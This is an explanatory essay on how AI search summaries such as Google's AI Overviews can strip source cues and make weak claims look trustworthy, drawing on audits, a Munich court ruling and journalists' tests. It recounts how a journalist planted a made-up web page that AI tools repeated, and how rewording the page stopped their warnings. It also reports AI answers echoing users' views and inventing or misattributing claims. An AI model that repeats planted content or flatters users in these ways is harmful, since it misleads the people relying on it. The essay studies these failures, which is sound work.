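# How AI summaries can turn untrusted content into trusted advice

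## What it means for a summary to make a dubious claim look trustworthy

An AI summarizer turns source texts into a shorter, reworded text for a person to read. Examples include email assistants that condense long threads and search engines that answer questions with a paragraph. *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides AI search into chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer from selected sources and take follow-up questions, and summaries such as Google's AI Overviews, which usually sit above an ordinary ranked list of links. People who study these systems disagree about how they affect weak claims. Some think a summary gives a weak claim credibility that its source lacked, while others think the software filters out most weak claims before anyone reads them.

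Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to its chief executive in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). In the United States, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 60% said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. Most people do not seek these summaries out. In Britain, 53% of adults say they see them often, and Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) attributes this mainly to search engines now including them.

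In a hypothetical case, a woman who keeps waking with leg cramps searches for "does vinegar help leg cramps". On an anonymous forum, a user has written that a tablespoon of cider vinegar in warm water before bed ended their cramps two weeks ago, though it could be coincidence. One person replies in agreement, and another says they got a sore stomach and no relief. Above the search results, the woman reads an AI summary: "Drinking a tablespoon of cider vinegar in warm water before bed helps prevent leg cramps at night." She would have dismissed the forum post, but after reading the summary she adds vinegar to her shopping list.

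On the forum, she would have seen the site's name, the username, the sloppy typing and the unhappy reply. These are all *source cues*, meaning anything that helps a reader judge where a claim comes from and how far to trust it. Most of them are also *discounting cues*, which are source cues that give a reader reason to believe a message less. A hospital's logo is a source cue that gives a reader reason to believe a message more.

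### Where the cues go

With an AI summary, readers lose some of the cues they use to judge sources because the system chooses the pages for them, starting before it writes anything. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, recounts from Google's documentation that the system runs several related searches across subtopics, draws on the results, and keeps finding supporting pages while the model writes the answer. Someone working from a list of links chooses the pages herself, and she sees a forum's name next to a health service's before she opens either. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that the extra effort of opening and comparing several sources encourages at least a basic level of critical thinking.

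The software's choice of sources also differs from the ranked list. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026. They found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of queries overall, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, including all twelve that began with "does". The woman with cramps used a form of query that tends to produce an overview.

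Retrieval can remove dubious claims as well as cues. Platforms without strong editorial moderation, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, made up 14.2% of the overviews' citations in that crawl, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page. Reddit alone accounted for less than 1% of citations. A forum post is therefore an unusual source for an AI Overview, but with billions of users, many overviews will still cite one.

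Next the system picks passages from the pages. It is likely to keep the sentence with the recipe, because that answers the question, and drop the username, the date and the reply about the sore stomach. Tone can be lost the same way, because the surrounding conversation is often what shows that a remark is a joke or a dare. Soon after AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, one suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, which people traced to an old forum post. Rijo reports that Liz Reid, Google's head of search at the time, blamed errors from that period partly on misread nuance.

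The model then rewrites passages from several pages into one piece of prose, which can lose attributions and hedges. An *attribution* ties a claim to whoever made it, as "one forum user reports" would have done for the vinegar tip. A *hedge* marks a claim as uncertain, as "could be coincidence" did. If the model drops both but keeps the claim, the summary presents a stranger's guess as its own statement of fact. Disagreement between sources can also become harder to see. Bailey observes that even an answer that lists several perspectives presents them as one package, whereas a list of links would have sent the reader to independent sources that disagree.

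A summary can be faithful to a page that is wrong, and the usual measure of accuracy misses this. That measure, *claim fidelity*, is how far the cited source supports the claims in the summary. Xu and colleagues measured it by having a language model break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of them, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on the remaining 1.4%. Fidelity and source quality were largely independent of each other in this data.

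The study could also detect almost no cases like the vinegar tip. Its crawler did not collect the text of posts on Reddit, Facebook and similar platforms, so a claim supported only by such a post would have counted as unsupported even if the summary matched it exactly. If every claim counted as unsupported in an overview that cited one of these platforms were in fact supported there, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The study's rules also limited claims to facts about the world and excluded statements about the source, so its count does not show when a summary has dropped an attribution.

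In the last step, presentation, the finished paragraph appears at the top of the page under the name of a product that the woman uses every day. Bailey writes that many readers take fluent, confident prose as a sign of truth. Bailey also writes that answers gain further credibility from appearing inside tools that people already trust for everyday work, such as search engines and email clients. At this stage, then, the product's own cues replace the earlier ones.

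Some of the old cues may remain in a small part of the interface. A *provenance display* is any part of an interface that shows which source a statement came from, from a bare link to a credibility label. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one link, with a median of eight. The forum's name could well appear beside the sentence about vinegar, but it helps only if the woman looks at it. Even then, the effect may not last. People can misjudge where a memory came from (psychologists call that judgement source monitoring), and a message they first discounted can grow more persuasive with time (the sleeper effect).

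### A measure of laundering

Losing cues does not by itself harm the reader. If vinegar does stop cramps, or if the software had good grounds for repeating the tip, a reader who believes the summary loses nothing by not seeing the forum. The problem arises when she believes the claim more strongly than the evidence warrants. We can quantify that excess with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The numbers that follow are invented, and only their relations matter.

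The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how often it turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, and the higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence. Then:

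new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one in five home remedies of this sort works, so the vinegar tip starts with a 20% probability of working. Suppose too that the forum's users recommend a remedy 60% of the time when it works and 40% of the time when it does not. Their recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, or a probability of about 27% (0.375/1.375). A post on this forum should therefore make the woman only a little more confident in the tip.

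But she saw only a confident sentence from a product she trusts, not the forum. She treats the product as a source that is nine times as likely to recommend a remedy when it works as when it doesn't, so her odds that the remedy works rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 69%.

The obvious conclusion is that the summary has pushed her 42 percentage points too high. That would be right if the summarizer repeated whatever it found on the forum. But it may have checked the tip against other pages, or declined to repeat tips that looked wrong, and in that case the appearance of the claim in the summary is itself evidence. Say that it passes on 80% of the forum's true claims and 30% of its false ones. It is easiest to see what this does by counting. Out of 1,000 remedies, 200 work and 800 do not. The forum's users recommend 120 of the first group and 320 of the second. The summarizer passes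 on 96 of the 120 and 96 of the 320. Half of the remedies that reach the reader work, so the warranted belief is 50%. (By the formula, the two ratios multiply: 1.5 × 80/30 = 4, and 0.25 × 4 gives even odds.)

*Laundering* is the amount by which the belief a summary produces exceeds the belief that the source and the summarizer's checking together warrant. Here it is 69% minus 50%, or 19 percentage points. It can happen without anyone intending it. For the woman's trust to be fully warranted, the summarizer would have to be six times as likely to pass on a true claim as a false one, for instance by passing on 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones, because 1.5 × 6 = 9, the ratio she credits it with. Fidelity to the source does not help, because a system that copied every forum claim word for word would pass on true and false claims at the same rate, giving its filtering a ratio of 1.

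The woman may be right to give the product's answers a ratio of 9 on average, since most of them rest on something better than a forum. But without the cues, she can't tell the vinegar tip from a sentence taken from a hospital's website, so she applies the average to both and believes the tip too much and the hospital too little. A survey of her overall trust in the product would miss both errors.

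How much she believes the claim is a separate question from whether she acts on it. *Reliance* means acting on an AI answer or adopting it, not just saying that one trusts it, and overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. A tablespoon of vinegar costs almost nothing, so trying it might make sense even if her belief is at 27%. Cancelling a doctor's appointment because she expects the vinegar to work makes no sense at 27%, but could start to look reasonable at 69%. The same difference in belief can be harmless or serious, depending on whether it is enough to make someone act.

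Both main views about summarizers fit this arithmetic but use different figures. Someone who thinks that summarizers launder claims expects them to pass on true and false claims at similar rates, and expects readers to trust the summary readily. With no filtering and a reader's ratio of 9, the gap is the full 42 points. Someone who thinks that summarizers filter might assume that they pass on 90% of the forum's true claims and only 10% of the false ones, which makes the warranted belief about 77%. If readers are wary of AI and treat the summary as evidence with a ratio of 4, they reach only 50% and so believe the summary too little.

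The second camp can also question the comparison with the forum. The example assumed that the woman would have shrugged at the post. Another reader might have found the post friendly and convincing, given it a ratio of 4, and ended at 50% where only 27% was warranted, with no AI involved. For her, a summarizer that dropped the tip would have been an improvement. We therefore need to know how well the software separates true claims from false ones, how much credit readers give the result, and how well those readers would have judged the source by themselves.

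## The view that summarizers launder dubious claims

People who hold this view expect the software to check little and readers to trust it anyway. Their argument has no single author. Journalists and researchers have each supplied parts of it, and put together it runs like this:

1. Readers believe a claim less when they can see that its source is weak. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, gave an example in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anyone who found him praising himself on his own website, he said, would think that he might be biased.
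2. A summary takes the source out of view. Germain grants that AI tools sometimes show a link. His interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, said that even when she follows one, she often cannot find the passage behind the summary.
3. The product then supplies credibility of its own. Bailey traces this to fluent prose and familiar tools. Germain adds that the company now answers the question itself, where it used to point to someone else's page, and many of the experts he interviewed thought people more likely to fall for false claims as a result.
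4. Few readers check. Toniolo (2026), in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell’IA per le ricerche su Google*, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, whose click rate was 8% when Google showed them an AI summary and 15% when it did not.
5. Readers therefore end up believing the claim more strongly than they would have at its source, although nobody has produced any new evidence for it.

Bailey calls the process "trustwashing" and gives reasons to expect it to grow with use. Research on *automation bias* finds that people trust automated systems too readily, especially when the system looks competent and they want to save time. Models trained on human feedback also tend to echo users' stated views, so users may trust a wrong answer because it matches what they already think. People also put less effort into a task when a tool does part of it. Bailey expects readers who get used to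 quick, authoritative-sounding answers to become less willing to question them, and calls this a "trust trap". The essay relies on existing research and presents no new experiment.

The conclusion also depends on the software filtering claims poorly, because if it filtered well, a claim's appearance in a summary would be new evidence that the claim is true. Most of the documented cases provide evidence about filtering and the loss of source cues, but much less about what readers believed.

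### Jokes repeated as advice

Toniolo recounts the pizza glue answer and one other from soon after AI Overviews launched in 2024. The first was to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The second was that a geologist at Berkeley recommended eating one small rock a day. The answers seem to have come from Reddit comments and The Onion, a satirical news site.

On The Onion, the site's name is readers' cue that an article is a joke. In the rock answer, the overview dropped that name but kept the geologist, who was part of the joke. Readers therefore saw a satirist's claim attributed to a scientist.

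Neither answer is good evidence that summaries fool people. Users shared them because they were absurd, and readers can still recognize an absurd claim after it has been summarized. A false claim that sounded reasonable would have gone through the same process unnoticed.

Both answers date from the product's early days. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which draws on 24,000 queries run in 243 countries, found that Google expanded AI Overviews from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. In the same data, the share of Covid queries answered by AI rose from 1% in 2024 to more than 66% a year later. An error that gets through can now reach far more people.

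### Planted pages

In February 2026, Germain tested how easily someone could plant a claim. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how good they were at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. "Every word is a lie", he later wrote in a BBC article quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). Within a day, Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to people who asked.

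Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim and that other chatbots occasionally noted that it might be a joke. Germain then changed the wording of his page, and the warnings seemed to stop. A check that a source can avoid by rewording its own page adds very little evidence, so this detail supports the laundering view better than the original stunt does.

After the BBC published the story, Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* found that Google no longer named any prominent technology journalists as competitive hot dog eaters. ChatGPT seemed to have dropped the claim too. When prompted further, Google's software described a "misinformation case" but linked to neither Germain's page nor his BBC article. This correction followed international publicity about one claim, so it is weak evidence of how the systems would treat other invented claims.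 Germain had also invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping, and they appeared in an overview when Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview.

Planting a claim can also fail. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer kept naming him as champion. Germain guesses that more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. If he is right, repeating a claim can make an AI more likely to state it, even if the repetition is on a page that denies it. Someone who controlled a network of sites, as a state propaganda operation might, could repeat a claim across them without needing press coverage.

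His question was unusual, though, because almost nobody else had written about the subject. Germain expects AI to do well on something like Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, and worse on product recommendations or recent news. The test is most informative about questions on which one interested party has done most of the writing, and these are common in commerce. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a list where a company had ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. He also found AI answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored content.

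Even if a company's ranking of itself is accurate, someone who reads it in a summary may not realize that the company wrote it, which would be obvious on the company's own website.

Some planted or junk claims are too dull to sound like jokes. Pickr's *Australian sites part of a misinformation effort breaking search* describes websites that invented a national rule requiring Australian drivers to keep their headlights on at all times. AI Overviews repeated the claim. A reader who knew that Australian states set their own road rules could have spotted the error.

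Only one of these cases involves people who apparently believed what they read. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated overviews to convince women that he played in the National Football League. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. Even if the allegation is true, the women also dealt with the man directly, so nobody can say how much the overviews contributed. The case also complicates the premise that few readers check what they are told, because a woman who looks up a stranger on Google is checking his claims, and she is using the overview to do it.

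### Conspiracy theories

Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, sampled what Google shows people who search for existing conspiracy theories, whereas journalists' tests start with a planted claim. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes the work, which appeared in the journal *Media International Australia*. The researchers chose two theories. Believers in "chemtrails", a theory from the 1990s, think the trails behind aircraft are part of a large programme to modify the weather or climate. Believers in the newer theory think "15-minute cities", an urban planning model, are a global elite's plan to monitor and control residents.

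For each topic, the team wrote general queries and queries that reflected conspiratorial belief, drawing examples from open forums and Google Trends. "15-minute cities" is a general query, while someone who searches for "15 minute city segregation" probably already suspects something. In an earlier paper from the project, *Searching for the Truth?* (2025), Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues built longer, conversational queries from forum posts by people who held conspiratorial views about geoengineering. For the 2026 study, the team collected the first page of Google's results for a week in January, then compared the overviews, the sources they linked to and the ordinary ranked lists.

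Most of the overviews did not endorse the theories. Those on chemtrails very rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory, and for both topics, the overviews that answered conspiratorial queries generally debunked the belief. The researchers criticized this debunking as thin because it often only labeled the belief "misinformation" without giving an argument.

The results were worse for 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", the overview explained how the two planning ideas overlap, then added that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". "Critics" is a vague attribution that could refer to a planner with doubts about data collection or a forum user who fears a globalist plot. It makes both sound respectable, and readers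 can't tell whose view they are getting.

A summary can lend support to a theory without using a dubious source. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) describes the team's earlier results for chemtrails. Google's ranked links were broadly reputable and much the same whatever stance the query expressed. But the overviews usually contained no explicit rebuttal, and the query "fake clouds" returned a general account of geoengineering. Someone who believes in fake clouds could take that account as confirmation that a real technology is behind them. If every sentence matched its source, a check of claim fidelity would find nothing wrong.

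Google replied to the 2026 study that overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content "to the words in your query", and that the vast majority are accurate. The first point is close to the researchers' finding, since a query that expresses suspicion will match pages that share it. Kasianenko and colleagues think Google could do better. Google demoted problematic chemtrails results after academic criticism in 2015, and they argue that the cleaner chemtrails overviews show it has guardrails it could extend to newer theories.

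The 12.5% is a share of overviews for queries that researchers designed on a single topic, so it doesn't estimate what ordinary searchers encounter. The ranked lists for the conspiratorial queries also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, but a searcher could see that these came from YouTube and Facebook.

### The German ruling

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled on whether an AI Overview is Google's own statement. Two related Munich publishing companies had asked for an injunction. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), a search in January for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "yes". It then described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, associated it with subscription traps and other companies, and ended with advice on what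 customers could do. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar overview.

German law treats a search engine that merely lists other people's pages as an *indirect interferer*, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court instead classed Google as a *direct interferer*, answerable for the statement as its own. The judges pointed out that the overview used its own words and structure, and that Google alone controls the algorithms. They gave most weight to the fact that none of the linked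 pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Earlier rulings had spared search engines a duty to check because nobody could use the internet without them and because they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The court found that neither reason applied to overviews, since people can find their way around the web from links alone and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

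Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges cited case law on newspaper readers who look only at the front page, under which a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. They found that the overview was also complete in itself and carried no sign of unreliability, so readers normally had no reason to check it. They added that if everyone had to open every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

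This is a very strong legal statement of the laundering argument, but the facts of the case fit it less well. The central falsehood, the tie to the other companies, was in none of the cited pages. The software had invented it, so there was no weak source to launder. A smaller part of the case fits the argument better. Google defended other accusations, such as that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, by pointing to complaints on review sites and forums. The court held that reviews by unknown users do not establish that a claim is true, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them in any way. By rewording the complaints as its own statements, Google had adopted them.

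The court rejected two of the publishers' requests and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. Connor reported in June, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google repeated that people "can dig deeper and verify".

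Other German courts have moved in the same direction. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm on related questions, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. But a Berlin court disagreed within days of the Munich judgment. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a note by the law firm Grünecker, describes the Berlin decision of 1 June, which rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. The judges held that users understand the AI texts as summaries of other people's websites.

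The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how an ordinary person reads an AI answer, which is partly an empirical question. The Munich judges settled it from the wording of the overviews and from precedents about headlines. That is a normal way to decide a case, but it doesn't show what readers think.

### Premises the cases do not establish

The documented cases are good evidence that summaries can strip a claim of cues about its source, and they show that the software's checking sometimes fails. None of them tests the premise that readers would have discounted the claim at its source. Germain's remark that visitors to his website would suspect him of bias is sensible, but he didn't ask any visitors.

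The Pew figures give some support to the premise that few readers check sources, but less than they seem to. The click rate was only 15% even without an AI summary, so most of the time people weren't opening sources before either. Click counts also don't record whether readers looked at the sites' names, which are visible without clicking both in a list of results and in the links beside an overview.

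Reported incidents also don't show how often summarizers launder false claims. Suppose that Google shows a billion overviews a day and that one in a million launders a false claim. That would be a thousand cases a day, enough for journalists to keep finding examples even though almost no readers would encounter one.

So far, only expert opinion and the Munich judges' view of the average user support the premise that a product's name and fluent prose add credibility. Only the FBI's allegation supports the conclusion that people believe a claim more when they read it in a summary. Testing that conclusion would require showing the same claim to one group at its source and to another in a summary, then asking both groups how much they believe it. Most of the people known to have asked an AI about hot-dog-eating journalists were reporters who already knew that Germain had made up the answer.

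## The view that summarizers filter dubious claims better than readers do

People who hold this view think summaries should be judged by comparing what someone believes after reading one with what the same person would have believed after an ordinary search. The laundering argument, in their view, wrongly compares summaries with a reader who would have opened the forum post, noticed the sloppy typing and moved on. Most people who search the web are in more of a hurry. They glance at a page of links, open one or none, and sometimes believe whatever they land on.

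Searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it, according to five experiments by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a 2023 study of 104 people, participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the web, and the average score for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Despite this mixed evidence, a defender of summaries needs to show only that people with a list of links can't reliably tell true claims from false ones.

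A summarizer can process every page it retrieves, where a person might read one or two, and it can use pages in languages the person doesn't know. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recalls AI finding a conspiracy theory's only existing rebuttal, which was in Turkish. If a summary opens by stating that a claim is false, the reader no longer needs the cues that would have warned her about it. The woman with leg cramps wouldn't need to see the forum username if the answer told her that nobody had good evidence that vinegar helps.

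Source cues can also mislead. Anyone can copy a logo, and a well-designed website can make a bad claim look respectable. A reader who judges by appearances will sometimes believe a forged page and ignore an accurate one that looks amateurish.

All of this depends on the software separating true claims from false ones better than its readers would.

### Chatbots, search engines and state propaganda

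In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites, tested AI tools and search engines on the same 15 false stories, which Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

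In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). This produced 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries from the top of those pages. NPR left out Yandex's summaries because Yandex rarely generated them.

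NPR checked whether each AI answer challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It rated an answer a debunk if it did all three, a complete fail if it did none, and "muddled" otherwise. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield said that if students did that well with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic". In the comparison with search, chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed in 18 of 120 (15%).

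Both scores are generous. If about a quarter of the chatbot answers were not clean debunks, about 30 must have been muddled, and the comparison did not count these as failures. A results page could pass with a single accurate link, even if the searcher had to scroll past several bad ones to find it. All 300 results also concern the same 15 stories, so a few difficult stories could account for much of the gap.

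Most of the 62 AI summaries debunked the falsehood, but they left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did, which means at least ten failed. Google's overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk them, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. The summaries did not appear for every question, so the comparison with the links is not exact. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. Bing no longer generates summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft.

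The chatbot results show that software can filter dubious claims. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from what they wrote about the claims rather than from avoiding these sites. For example, ChatGPT's answer about a petition against Taiwan's president included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A reader given only a list of links would have had to work that out. The answer therefore added a discounting cue, whereas on the laundering view AI summaries remove such cues.

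The weaker results for AI summaries support the laundering view, because people see these summaries without asking for them. A search engine makes its page worse when it puts a misleading answer above less misleading links. But Google's overviews, which reach billions of people, did well, so the test is better evidence against Bing's summaries than against AI summaries in general.

Chatbots could also make dubious claims look as if they came from trusted sources. When researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a fake Le Point video spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI said it could not find official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph of its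 answer. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, doubted that a caveat so far down would do much good. People who watched the video might also have thought it came from Le Point, as its makers intended, but they had a chance to notice something odd about it that readers of Meta AI's answer did not have.

Chatbots did much worse in an earlier NewsGuard audit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of chatbot answers on news topics containing false information had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. During that year the chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining to answer, and they sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established publications for the originals. These results show that web access alone doesn't make chatbots good filters. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions, so the difference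 between their figures doesn't show that chatbots have improved.

### The pages behind Google's overviews

Thirty questions about propaganda reveal little about everyday searches. Xu and colleagues' crawl of trending queries covers a much wider range of searches, but they examined the answers' sources and support, not whether the answers were true.

The team scored the sources with a published measure called PC1, which combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites into one number between 0 and 1. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between sites. PC1 covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

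The links in overviews had an average credibility score of 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the first-page results beside them. The overviews' sources were significantly more credible in 14 of the 19 subject categories and significantly less credible in none. Links from cited sites that didn't appear on the first page averaged 0.758, slightly more than the other citations, so Google wasn't just picking the best first-page results. Only 3.4% of the links from those sites led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 18.5% of the other citations.

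These figures are the filtering view's best evidence that the software chooses good pages, but they depend on the measure. PC1 covers only 60.5% of the overviews' links and 51.8% of the first-page links. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other measures, each time using only links that PC1 also covered. Overviews again scored higher on two of them, but PC1 draws on both, so they are not independent checks. The third, which estimates a news site's reliability from its hyperlinks with other news sites, showed no significant difference. On the links that this measure covered, the PC1 gap fell from 0.087 to 0.005. The overviews' advantage may therefore come mainly from citing fewer social media pages, and little of it from choosing better news sites.

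The advantage also shrinks or reverses when the comparison includes only the top one to five links. People are most likely to read those links, so they are a better baseline for this argument than the whole first page.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared the sources of Google's overviews with the top five ordinary results, which a reader might have opened instead, and found that the overviews' sources were slightly less well documented. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI built for testing medical AI. They scored the pages on six standard criteria for health websites, including whether a page had a credentialed author, gave its sources and disclosed its funding. The ordinary results did better on four criteria, and there was no significant difference on the other two. Overviews cited more commercial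 publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while academic health systems and government services were more common in the ordinary results. The differences in the scores were small.

### Support and truth

Citing good pages is of limited use if the summary doesn't match them. Xu and colleagues checked claims with Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which counted a claim as supported if a cited page backed it directly or in broader terms. Most of the 11.0% of claims that failed were not mentioned on any cited page. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. Another said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and overturned only two.

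The correlation between credibility and support was only about 0.045, perhaps because a model can add an unsupported detail to an answer drawn from Reuters as easily as to one drawn from a blog. It can also misread a good page. In an example from The Decoder, an overview found the right tourism website for a question about a river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river.

Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages backed only 56.7% of the statements they were able to check, compared with 94.8% of the health claims in Xu and colleagues' study. They also estimated that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. The two teams used different checking models, and the HealthBench questions were harder. Those questions averaged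 44 words, while most trending queries had three words or fewer, so neither percentage describes health searches in general.

The filtering view depends more on whether an answer is true than on whether its links support it, because a model could give the right answer and link to the wrong page. Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews on 1,609 short factual questions. About 91% of the overviews it could assess contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi did not count an overview as fully supported if even one detail lacked support. A Google spokesperson, quoted in TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, said that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people search for.

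Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. On a general check, 93.4% contained no factual errors, and 94.9% of answers to emergency questions referred the person to care with suitable urgency. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had also warned of specific inaccurate or harmful claims, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. Most of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content rather than false statements.

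Accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported an answer, and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model answers mainly from its training and then finds links to match, although their data can't settle this. If they are right, most of the filtering happens inside the model, and the links beside an answer are a poor guide to whether to believe it. The researchers did not grade the top five search results against the physicians' criteria, so it is unclear whether someone who read those instead would have seen more or fewer harmful claims than the overview contained.

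### Google's own defence

Google has made a version of the filtering argument since the pizza glue episode. Google's *AI Overviews*, a 2024 blog post, contrasted overviews with chatbots and said that overviews were "not simply generating an output based on training data". Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that a customized Gemini model works alongside the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts, and aims to show only information that high-quality web results support. Google says it applies stricter standards to sources on subjects such as health and money, and tries to show overviews only when it is highly confident in the answer.

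Google's description fits some of the evidence better than the rest. If the 2026 health audit's suggestion about training is correct, the model relies on its web results less than Google implies. Google also calls the supporting pages "top web results", but 30% of cited domains are missing from the first page. The two are hard to reconcile unless the phrase includes results from the related searches that the system runs in the background. A user who sees only the results for her own query can't check which pages ranked at the top of those searches.

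Google says it includes links to support the information in the overview and to let people "dig deeper", because people come to Search for a range of perspectives. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells people to click the links and check anything important in more than one place. The filtering view, however, is based on the observation that most people don't do this.

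### Questions that only poor pages answer

Good average performance doesn't help someone whose question no good page answers. Google acknowledges this problem, which it calls a *data void*. Uncommon searches may have little high-quality information available, and worse material can appear instead, as Germain's hot dog ranking did. Google says it has tried to stop overviews from appearing on such searches.

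Wack and other researchers have measured how much better models do when good pages exist. Abu-Fadel reports that the models they tested rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that none had. Suppose the models accept 90% of true claims in both groups (an invented figure). A model's acceptance of a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 90/7, or about 13, if fact-checkers have covered the subject, and 90/24, or about 4, if they haven't. A reader who started at even odds should be 93% confident in the claim in the first case and 79% in the second. A reader who can't tell which case she is in will probably trust both answers equally.

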